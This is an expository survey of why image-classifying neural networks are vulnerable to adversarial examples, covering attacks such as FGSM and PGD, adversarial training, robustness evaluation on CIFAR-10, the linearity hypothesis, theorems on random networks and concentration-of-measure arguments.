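# Why neural networks are adversarially vulnerable: explanations and theoretical limits

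## What adversarial examples are and what an explanation must account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while its correct label stays the same. Most research concerns neural networks that sort images into classes. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which training fits to labelled examples. Such a network may classify a photograph correctly but call an altered copy an ostrich, even though a person cannot tell the two pictures apart. Researchers first described the effect in deep networks in 2013. They have since made networks considerably harder to fool, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli still considered the problem unsolved in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), and researchers do not agree on its cause.

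### Classifiers, budgets and accuracy

The usual test dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The set of all such lists, $[0,1]^{3072}$, is the input space.

A classifier assigns a label to every point in the input space. A neural network does this with a score function, which gives each class $c$ a probability $p(c \mid x)$ for the input $x$, and predicts the class with the highest probability. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the prediction switches from one class to another. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The gradient of the loss with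 respect to the input lists the rate at which the loss changes as each of the 3,072 colour values increases. Anyone who has the network's parameters can compute this gradient with little computation.

A perturbation budget $\epsilon$ defines "slightly" by capping the size, in a stated norm, of the perturbation $\delta$ that the attacker adds to the input. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10 the most common choice is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this attacker may move every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. If all 3,072 values move by the full amount, the change has an ℓ2 length of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, while two points drawn at random from the input space are roughly 22.6 apart. Researchers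 who use an ℓ2 budget often allow 0.5 on these images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of defended models, treats this as a weaker threat than 8/255 in ℓ∞.

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Leaving the input alone is one of the permitted changes, so robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy.

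### The 2013 discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the assumption, widely held in computer vision, that a network that classifies an image correctly will also correctly classify every image close enough to it. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ such that $x + r$ is still a valid image and the network assigns it the label $l$. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a standard numerical optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for the label $l$, and searched over the weight until the network assigned $l$.

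The search succeeded for every image tried and every network studied. AlexNet, then a leading network for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), classified a series of pictures correctly but labeled them all "ostrich" after the search altered them. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 steps.

A model does not have to be deep to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an average distortion of 0.062 was enough to make a plain linear classifier misclassify every image, compared with 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. A very strong penalty on the linear classifier's weights raised the necessary distortion to 0.14, but also raised its test error from 7.4% to 20%. Soon afterwards, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) disputed the common interpretation of these results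 as a flaw of deep networks in particular.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested, as a tentative explanation, that adversarial inputs form pockets of extremely low probability that are nonetheless dense, like the rational numbers among the reals. A test set would then almost never contain an adversarial input, even though one lies next to virtually every test image. They said they did not understand how often such pockets occur.

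### Attacks and adversarial training

Later attacks mostly follow the gradient directly. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back within the budget if needed, and repeats. This is projected gradient descent (PGD). A cruder version uses the whole budget in one step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found that the runs ended far apart but at very similar loss values, and conjectured from this that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

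If PGD comes close to the worst case, a network can train against the worst case. Adversarial training replaces the ordinary goal of a low average loss with

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted change that most increases the loss on a given image. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses parameters that keep the loss low even after that change. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the parameters on the altered images instead of the originals. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attackers with full access to the network, and 64% against attackers without that access.

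### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

The definition of robust accuracy covers every change within the budget. Nobody can try them all, so researchers measure the share of images on which their attacks fail. A better attack might succeed on some of these images, so the measured share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

The gap can be very large. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to attackers. Some inserted operations with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient exploded or vanished. The adversarial examples still existed, and attacks that approximated the missing derivatives or averaged over the randomness broke six of the seven defences completely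 and the other partially.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) then introduced a standard test, AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally published in 48 of 49 cases, and in eight the drop exceeded 30 percentage points. RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, ranks models by AutoAttack and corrects the score when someone finds a stronger attack. Four of the 98 defended models on its CIFAR-10 list now have robust accuracy below 2%.

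Even AutoAttack can miss a weakness specific to one design, and researchers still overestimate robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced one defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 62% to 11% with attacks adapted to it. In November 2026, *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* described networks that seem to become robust late in training when tested with PGD but have almost no robust accuracy under two stronger attacks.

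A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. One small network on the leaderboard is provably robust on 32.24% of test images and classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. Its standard accuracy, however, is only 44.73%.

### The facts to explain

The size of the change needed to fool a network depends on the model, but 8/255 is more than enough for ordinary networks. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 66.5% when each colour value could change by up to 1/255, 3.7% at 3/255 and 0.7% at 5/255.

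Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change has almost no effect on accuracy. In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 produced 100% error in the network they targeted. Random noise of that size produced 2.2% to 2.6% error, barely above the networks' ordinary error of about 2%. Even when noise about sixteen times larger left the digits hardly readable, the networks classified about half of them correctly. So the networks are vulnerable to changes in particular directions in the input space, and an explanation must account for why those directions are so damaging and so rare.

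Almost every architecture is vulnerable to adversarial examples, including linear classifiers, fully connected networks and convolutional networks. Training on class labels cannot be the whole cause, because CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and never trains on a fixed list of classes, is also vulnerable.

Examples made for one model often fool another, an effect known as transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Examples made for a network trained on one half raised the error of its counterpart trained on the other half to only 5.9%. When they scaled up the same changes to a size of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of equal size. A second network with a different layout, but trained on the same half as the target, got 98% of the scaled-up examples wrong. Two networks can therefore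 share whatever these changes exploit without having any training images in common, though they share more of it when trained on the same data. Not all adversarial examples transfer. Crawford and colleagues found that 23.1% of successful examples at a budget of 1/255 had almost no effect on the averaged output of four retrained copies of the same network. At 8/255, there were no such examples.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding one fixed, nearly invisible pattern to natural images makes a network misclassify most of them, and that the same pattern also works on other networks. This is hard to reconcile with any explanation in which each image has its own pocket of errors nearby, unrelated to those of other images.

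Finally, adversarial training greatly reduces adversarial vulnerability but does not eliminate it. The following CIFAR-10 scores at 8/255 come from RobustBench, which listed 98 defended models when Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026. WideResNets are a family of convolutional networks, and the two numbers in their names are depth and width.

| Network | Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
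|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | adversarial | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | adversarial, 20 million synthetic images | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (top entry) | adversarial, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Bartoldson and colleagues produced the top entry and also used scaling laws to estimate how far this approach can go. Bunzel names a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust, citing its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but a better attack has since lowered its leaderboard score to 73.10%. Outside the leaderboard, *DIGN* (2026), from November, reports a higher score of 76.11% under AutoAttack for a defence built on noise. Randomness was among the things that misled earlier gradient attacks, so this score can't count as a record until the defence has been tested against attacks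 adapted to it.

Even the top network fails on about a quarter of test images under changes that people hardly notice, and its protection is specific to the budget, the maximum size of change allowed. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 but only 14.2% at 16/255. The 8/255 result is for PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class, which is a milder test than AutoAttack.

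### Three separate questions

"Why are neural networks adversarially vulnerable?" covers several questions that need different kinds of answers, and much of the disagreement in the literature comes from people answering different ones.

A classifier has adversarial examples if the small region of permitted changes around a typical input contains a point with the wrong label. This is a geometric property of the classifier, and a proof can settle whether it holds without anyone running an attack. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives a proof of this kind.

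An explanation must account for why adversarial examples are easy to find. A point that the network mislabels could exist within the budget and still be hard to find, since the region has 3,072 dimensions and random sampling almost never hits such a point. Yet on ordinary networks, a few gradient steps are enough to find one. The defences that Athalye and colleagues later broke also had adversarial examples, but the usual attack missed them. A proof that mislabelled points lie nearby therefore doesn't explain why gradient attacks succeed.

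An explanation must account for why ordinary training produces networks that have adversarial examples. The table lists the same architecture twice, a WideResNet-28-10 with 0.0% robust accuracy after ordinary training and 67.31% after adversarial training on extra data. The network therefore has parameter settings that resist most attacks at this budget, but ordinary training does not reach them. An argument that adversarial examples are unavoidable for every classifier could explain some of the failures that remain after adversarial training, but not the gap between 67% and zero, which must come from the data, the training objective or which solution the optimiser reaches.

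## Many small changes that add up: the linearity hypothesis and random networks

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. When Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples a year earlier, a common guess was that deep networks are extremely nonlinear, so their decisions change abruptly between training images. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still listed linearity as one of several proposed explanations.

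### The argument for a weighted sum

The simplest classifier for two classes multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products, and predicts one class if the score $w \cdot x$ is above a threshold and the other class if it is below. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $\epsilon$ adds a change $\delta$, which shifts the score by $w \cdot \delta$. The shift is largest when every input value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight:

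$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w \cdot \delta \;=\; \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| \;=\; \epsilon \|w\|_1 .$$

The sum of the absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$, is called the ℓ1 norm. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the norm equals $mn$, so the shift is $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than $\epsilon$.

Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, all of size $m$, some positive and some negative. At the usual budget of 8/255, the worst change shifts the score by $3072 \times 8/255 \times m \approx 96m$. If the attacker instead picks the sign of each change at random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is only $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \times m \approx 1.7m$. The worst change therefore shifts the score about 55 times as far as a typical random change of the same size. The shift from a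 random change would have to be more than 27 standard deviations from its mean to reach even half the worst case. This accounts for two of the facts to be explained, that random noise is nearly harmless and that harmful directions are very rare.

Deep networks are not weighted sums, but their designers have made them fairly linear on purpose, because linear behaviour makes them easier to train. The most common unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss around an input as if it were linear. Its gradient then plays the role of the weights, and the worst change is

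$$\delta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It requires one gradient computation per image, whereas Szegedy and colleagues ran a full numerical optimisation for each one.

On MNIST digits with a budget of 0.25, a linear classifier got 99.9% of the attacked digits wrong. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A budget of 0.25 is large, but people can still read the digits because MNIST pixels are almost all black or white. On rescaled CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 0.1, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15% wrong. If the loss curved sharply within these budgets, a single step along the initial gradient should often have failed to cause an error.

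Goodfellow and colleagues also traced the network's class scores along the attack direction. The scores were visibly piecewise linear, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes. The errors therefore fill broad regions and are not scattered like the rational numbers among the reals. Broad regions would also help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If different networks learn similar weights from similar data, the same direction should cause errors in all of them. To test this, they gave examples made for the maxout network to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function network, which responds only near stored points and is much less linear. Among examples that both models got wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, against 54.3% for the radial basis function network. They concluded that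 linear behaviour explains a significant proportion of the shared mistakes but not all of them.

Training on a mixture of original images and FGSM examples reduced the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network was trained with random noise of the same size instead, the error was still 86.2%, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

### Why the number of inputs is not enough

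The formula $\epsilon m n$ gives the shift in the score, but the prediction changes only if the shift exceeds the score's distance from the threshold. Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that this distance can also grow with $n$, in which case extra inputs give the attacker no advantage.

They tested this on MNIST by training two linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, one on the original 28 × 28 pixel images and one on images enlarged to 200 × 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7% on ordinary digits. Fooling them on 99% of the test set required changes with ℓ2 lengths of 4.6 and 31, respectively. Both work out to about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier with 51 times as many inputs was no easier to fool.

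Their second example has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. If each of the 5,000 weights on the right has size $m$ and the threshold lies halfway between the classes, a white image scores $2500m$ above the threshold, but an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 can shift the score by only about $157m$. To reach the threshold, the attacker would have to change each pixel on the right by 0.5, which would turn that half grey and leave a person unable to name the class either. High dimension and linearity are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

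Adversarial vulnerability doesn't require high dimension either. If a classifier has only two inputs and one hardly varies in the data, its boundary line can separate the classes perfectly and still pass very close to every data point. Tanay and Griffin call this effect boundary tilting.

We can repair the original argument by comparing the worst shift with the score itself. Take input values centred on zero with a typical size of 0.5, and again 3,072 weights of size $m$. If the weights line up perfectly with the image, the score is $1536m$, and the attacker's shift of $96m$ is small by comparison. If the weights have nothing to do with the image, the products mostly cancel and the score is around $28m$, so the same shift is more than three times as large as the score. The classifier's vulnerability therefore depends on how well its weights match the pattern that separates the classes. Linear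 classifiers on MNIST match it fairly well, and fooling them takes large, visible changes. Tanay and Griffin noted that these changes resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. The changes that fool deep networks on photographs are far smaller and look like noise.

### Large gradients

For a deep network, the counterpart of $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ is $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, so the question becomes how large the gradient is. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, found that its size depends on how networks start out. Before training, engineers set each weight at random. They choose the variance in inverse proportion to the number of inputs that the unit receives, since otherwise signals would grow or fade from layer to layer. For a unit connected to all $d$ input values, a typical weight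 then has size $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the worst shift is about

$$\epsilon \times d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \epsilon \sqrt{d}.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues kept the weight size $m$ fixed, so they predicted that sensitivity would grow in proportion to $d$. Under the corrected $\sqrt{d}$ rule, moving from CIFAR-10 images to photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 49 times as many values, makes an untrained network about 7 times as sensitive. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this rule holds at the start of training for a wide class of ReLU networks, including fully connected and convolutional ones. Their theorems do not cover residual networks, which include the WideResNets on the RobustBench leaderboard.

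To test whether the rule still holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks at each size. Standard accuracy did not depend on image size, but the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and adversarial vulnerability rose with it. Adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size and, when strong enough, removed it.

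This seems to contradict Tanay and Griffin's finding that enlarged digit images were no easier to attack. The difference probably comes from the weights. When an image contains several copies of each pixel, a classifier can split the original weight equally among the copies, which leaves both the score and $\|w\|_1$ unchanged. A linear classifier with a penalty on large weights will do roughly that. A deep network starts with random weights that differ from copy to copy, and ordinary training does little to even them out, because the differences do no harm on ordinary images. If so, extra inputs make a network easier to attack only when training leaves it sensitive to meaningless differences among them.

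Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also trained networks with several defences, at various strengths, and compared each network's average gradient norm with its vulnerability. The results for all the defences fell almost on a single curve. Directly penalising the gradient gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as adversarial training with PGD, the standard multi-step attack. The attacks in this comparison moved pixel values by only 0.5% of their range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. The experiment is therefore good evidence about very small changes but weaker evidence about the standard budget, because the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss over longer distances.

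The linear approximation can be a very poor guide for networks trained on one-step adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues found that such networks resist the one-step attack but remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks. If the loss were linear within the perturbation budget, a single step would find the worst case and further steps would gain nothing. The loss of these networks must therefore curve near the training images, which makes the one-step attack fail without removing the adversarial examples.

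Networks that withstand strong attacks tend to be more linear around their inputs, so linearity alone does not explain vulnerability. In *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved around the inputs, and that penalising curvature directly also makes networks more robust. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), Qin and colleagues also improved robustness by penalising departures from linearity. If the loss is linear within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, no attack can raise it by more than $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$. A small gradient at the image therefore guarantees safety when the loss is linear, but not when it curves. The original hypothesis is right that near-linearity lets a one-step attack succeed, but the damage comes from the size of the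 gradient.

### Networks with random weights

The weights of an untrained network are random, so they are completely unrelated to the images. Theorems published since 2020 show that almost every such network has adversarial examples very close to any given input, and that following the gradient finds them. Because a random network hasn't learned any correct answers, "adversarial example" here means a nearby input at which the network's single output changes sign.

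A random linear function shows why one might expect this. Its $d$ weights $w$ are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance $1/d$, and its input $x$ has length $\|x\| = \sqrt{d}$, so a typical input value has size 1. The score $w \cdot x$ then has a standard deviation of 1, and its gradient, $w$, has length close to 1. A step of length about $|w \cdot x|$ against the gradient brings a positive score down to zero, and a slightly longer step makes it negative. Flipping the sign therefore typically takes a step of length around 1, which is a fraction $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length, and a much shorter step in any direction is not enough.

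The theorems extend this to networks by showing that their output $f$ is close enough to linear around $x$. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, by Daniely and Mehalel, has the most transparent version of the proof. With high probability over the random weights, and for some constants $a$ and $C$:

1. The output is not large: $|f(x)| \le a$.
2. The gradient is not small: $\|\nabla f(x)\| \ge C$.
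3. The gradient barely changes nearby: at every point within a distance $2a/C$ of $x$, it differs from $\nabla f(x)$ by at most $C/3$.

Suppose $f(x)$ is positive, and take one step of length $2a/C$ in the direction opposite to $\nabla f(x)$. At every point along the way, the output falls at a rate of at least $C - C/3 = 2C/3$. Over the whole step it falls by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3} > a,$$

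so it ends up below zero. Since $a$ and $C$ do not grow with $d$, the step has a length of order 1, or $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$.

It is easiest to see why the three facts hold in the two-layer network studied by Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. It has $k$ hidden neurons and computes

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1 \psi(w_1 \cdot x) + a_2 \psi(w_2 \cdot x) + \dots + a_k \psi(w_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}},$$

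where $\psi$ is the activation function, such as ReLU, each $w_\ell$ is a random weight vector like the one above, and each $a_\ell$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The output is a sum of $k$ terms with random signs, divided by $\sqrt{k}$, so it has order 1. The gradient is a similar sum of the vectors $w_\ell$, each multiplied by $\psi'(w_\ell \cdot x)$. These multipliers depend on the weights only through their component along $x$. The other components remain random and independent, so the sum behaves like a random vector with a length of order 1. Finally, a step of length $R$ in a given direction changes the input to each neuron by only about $R/\sqrt{d}$. If $R$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$, few ReLU neurons switch on or off, and the gradient stays almost the same. The hard part of the proof is to show this for all nearby points at once, and most of the restrictions on the width of the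 network come from there.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions of input space, and its slope changes at the borders between them. The paper computed these regions along one-step attack directions in trained networks. The attack crossed many regions, usually more than a random direction did, which the paper took to falsify the linear explanation. This result rules out exact linearity but not approximate linearity. In a random two-layer network with 3,072 inputs and a million neurons, a step of length 1 switches roughly 5,700 neurons on or off, crossing a border each time, yet the gradient hardly changes. Testing approximate linearity would require measuring how much the slope changes rather than counting the borders crossed.

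### How far the theorems reach

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem in the series in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*. They assumed that each layer is much narrower than the one before it, so that even if a nearby input switches off many neurons, the remaining weights carry enough signal to keep the gradient from vanishing. The proof shows that the gradient stays large but not that it stays nearly constant, so the attack has to take many small steps. They stressed that their result holds for any distribution of inputs, including those on which some other classifier would be perfectly robust. They considered that the interesting case because people evidently classify images without being fooled in this way.

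Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the need for shrinking layers in networks with any fixed number of layers. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, then removed the upper limit on width. Montanari and Wu avoided the hardest step by showing that the network is nearly linear along the gradient direction alone, which is all that a one-step attack needs. Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because each layer reuses the same few weights at every image position, so much less randomness is available. Daniely and Mehalel split each layer's input into spatial frequencies, on which a convolution acts separately, and analysed each of these smaller problems. An earlier theorem by Daniely had shown only that adversarial examples exist in such networks,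 at a greater distance and without a way to find them.

| Theorem | Networks with random weights | Condition on width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fully connected, ReLU, fixed depth | each layer far narrower than the last | many small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers, smooth or ReLU | less than exponential in $d$; for ReLU, also somewhat more than $d$ | one step |
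| Bartlett and colleagues | fully connected, ReLU, fixed depth | no layer vastly wider than another | one step |
| Montanari and Wu | fully connected, almost any activation | none, as long as width grows with $d$ | one step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, smooth activation, fixed depth | must not grow much between layers | one step |

Some of these results do not apply to any existing network. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires the narrowest layer to have at least $(C\ell \log d_{\max})^{240\ell}$ units, which is too many to build, where $\ell$ is the number of hidden layers, $d_{\max}$ is the largest width and $C$ is a constant. The effect appears at much smaller sizes. Bubeck and colleagues sampled 10,000 combinations of a random network and an input. With one hidden layer, a single gradient step flipped the network's output in every case once the input dimension and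 the number of neurons both exceeded 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers showed the same effect at somewhat larger sizes.

Depth does eventually matter. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a random ReLU network with at least $d^3$ layers computes an almost constant function with high probability, so changing the input's direction never flips the output's sign. For CIFAR-10 images, $d^3$ is about 29 billion layers. It is unknown how sensitivity declines between a handful of layers and that depth.

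The scale in the theorems is compatible with experiments on trained networks, though only in order of magnitude, because the theorems leave the constants unspecified. The quantity $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is the root-mean-square input value. If this is 0.5 for an image, a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over all 3,072 values moves each of them by about 2/255. Crawford and colleagues' ordinary network lost most of its accuracy between 1/255 and 3/255.

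The random model also reproduces universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that fool a network on most images. Bubeck and colleagues noted that in the two-layer ReLU network, the attacker can replace the gradient with the direction $\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell$, which does not depend on the input.

### From random to trained networks

A theorem about almost all random networks does not necessarily hold for trained ones, because training selects very unusual weights. Training could make a network more robust by raising its output on real images or by shrinking its gradient, and the adversarially trained networks on RobustBench show that much more robust weights exist. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear to be vulnerable for the same reason as random ones.

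The proof does carry over if training changes the network very little. In a very wide network, tiny changes to each weight can together be enough to fit the training data. Theorists call this lazy training. As long as the output stays of order 1 and the input gradient changes by only a small fraction of its length, the argument about one gradient step still holds with slightly different constants. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022), Wang, Ullah and colleagues proved that a single gradient step still finds adversarial examples in two-layer ReLU networks trained this way, even when the networks generalise well. Practical networks, though, usually move much further from their starting point and learn new features.

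For training that goes further, Montanari and Wu cite a theorem that two-layer ReLU networks are not robust once they have learned to classify their training set perfectly. The theorem applies only when the number of training examples is at most about $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 images for CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000.

Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They rescaled each image to length $\sqrt{d} = 28$, which makes the random-weight scale $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ equal to 1. For most of 1,000 test digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units, so these trained networks were only a few times harder to fool than that scale suggests. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a possible reason by tracking gradient norms during training. The norms fell on the training images but rose on the test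 images, and the gap grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. The researchers suggested that away from the training points, networks tend to return to the large gradients they had at the start.

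## Concentration of measure and the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable

The theorems about random weights concern particular networks. In 2018, several groups proved results that hold for every classifier, whatever its architecture or training, as long as the data are suitably spread out over a high-dimensional space. The results rely on concentration of measure, which means that nearly every point in such a space is close to any set that is not very small. If a classifier's errors form such a set, nearly every input that it classifies correctly is close to one that it misclassifies.

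### Isoperimetry and the Gaussian case

An isoperimetric inequality sets a minimum on how much a set grows when nearby points are added to it. In the classical version, the sphere has the smallest area of all closed surfaces that enclose a given volume, so a thin layer adds less volume to a ball than an equally thin layer adds to any other shape of the same volume. The theorems about adversarial examples use probability instead of volume. For an error set with probability $\mu$, they give a lower bound on the probability that an input lies within a distance $r$ of the set.

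For the normal (Gaussian) distribution, the bound is exact. Suppose each of the $n$ coordinates of an input is an independent normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the inverse of $\Phi$.

1. Among all sets with probability $\mu$, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) grows most slowly. This is the hard step, which Borell and also Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in the 1970s.
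2. The distribution looks the same in every direction, so the half-space can be the set where $x_1 \le t$. Its probability is $\Phi(t/\sigma)$, which equals $\mu$ when $t = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$.
3. The points within $r$ of this half-space are those with $x_1 \le t + r$, and their probability is $\Phi((t+r)/\sigma)$.

Substituting $t$ gives a bound for every error set of probability $\mu$:

$$P(\text{an error lies within } r) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

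With an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is $-2.33$, so half of all points lie within $2.33\sigma$ of an error, and 99% lie within $4.65\sigma$. These distances do not depend on $n$, but the typical length of a point is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or about $55\sigma$ in 3,072 dimensions. For half of all points, the distance to an error is therefore at most about 4% of the point's length. Reducing the error rate increases these distances only slowly. With one error in a million, half of all points still lie within $4.75\sigma$ of an error.

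### Theorems that start from an error rate

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as *Adversarial Spheres*. The classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, an input lies on. Among sets that cover a given fraction of a sphere, round caps grow the slowest when expanded to include all points within a fixed distance. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is therefore at most of order $-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\mu$ is the fraction of the inner sphere that is misclassified, $n$ is the input dimension, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

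They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. Gradient search still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. For an error rate of one in ten million, the formula gives a limit of about 0.23. Networks of three different designs came close to the limit.

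Measuring the length of the input also solves the task perfectly. One of the designs learned to do this when it had unlimited training data, and it then had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that needs only a modest amount of data to classify almost every point correctly, attacked or not. The theorem therefore explains why a small error rate is enough to make a network vulnerable on the spheres, but it doesn't explain why the error rate stays above zero.

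Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the argument does not depend on the exact shape of the slowest-growing set. It is enough that every set with at least half the probability comes within a distance $b$ of more than 99% of points. Suppose the error set has probability 1%. If fewer than half of all points were within $b$ of an error, the remaining points would have more than half the probability, so more than 99% of points would lie within $b$ of them. This is impossible, because the errors make up 1% of points and all lie further than $b$ from the remaining points. So at least half of all points lie within $b$ of an error, and applying the assumption to these points shows that more than 99% of all points lie within $2b$ of an error.

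This argument applies to many more distributions. For example, if an input consists of $n$ independent components, an attacker needs to replace only on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ of them. The argument shows that errors exist nearby but not how to find them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks whose running time is polynomial in the input size.

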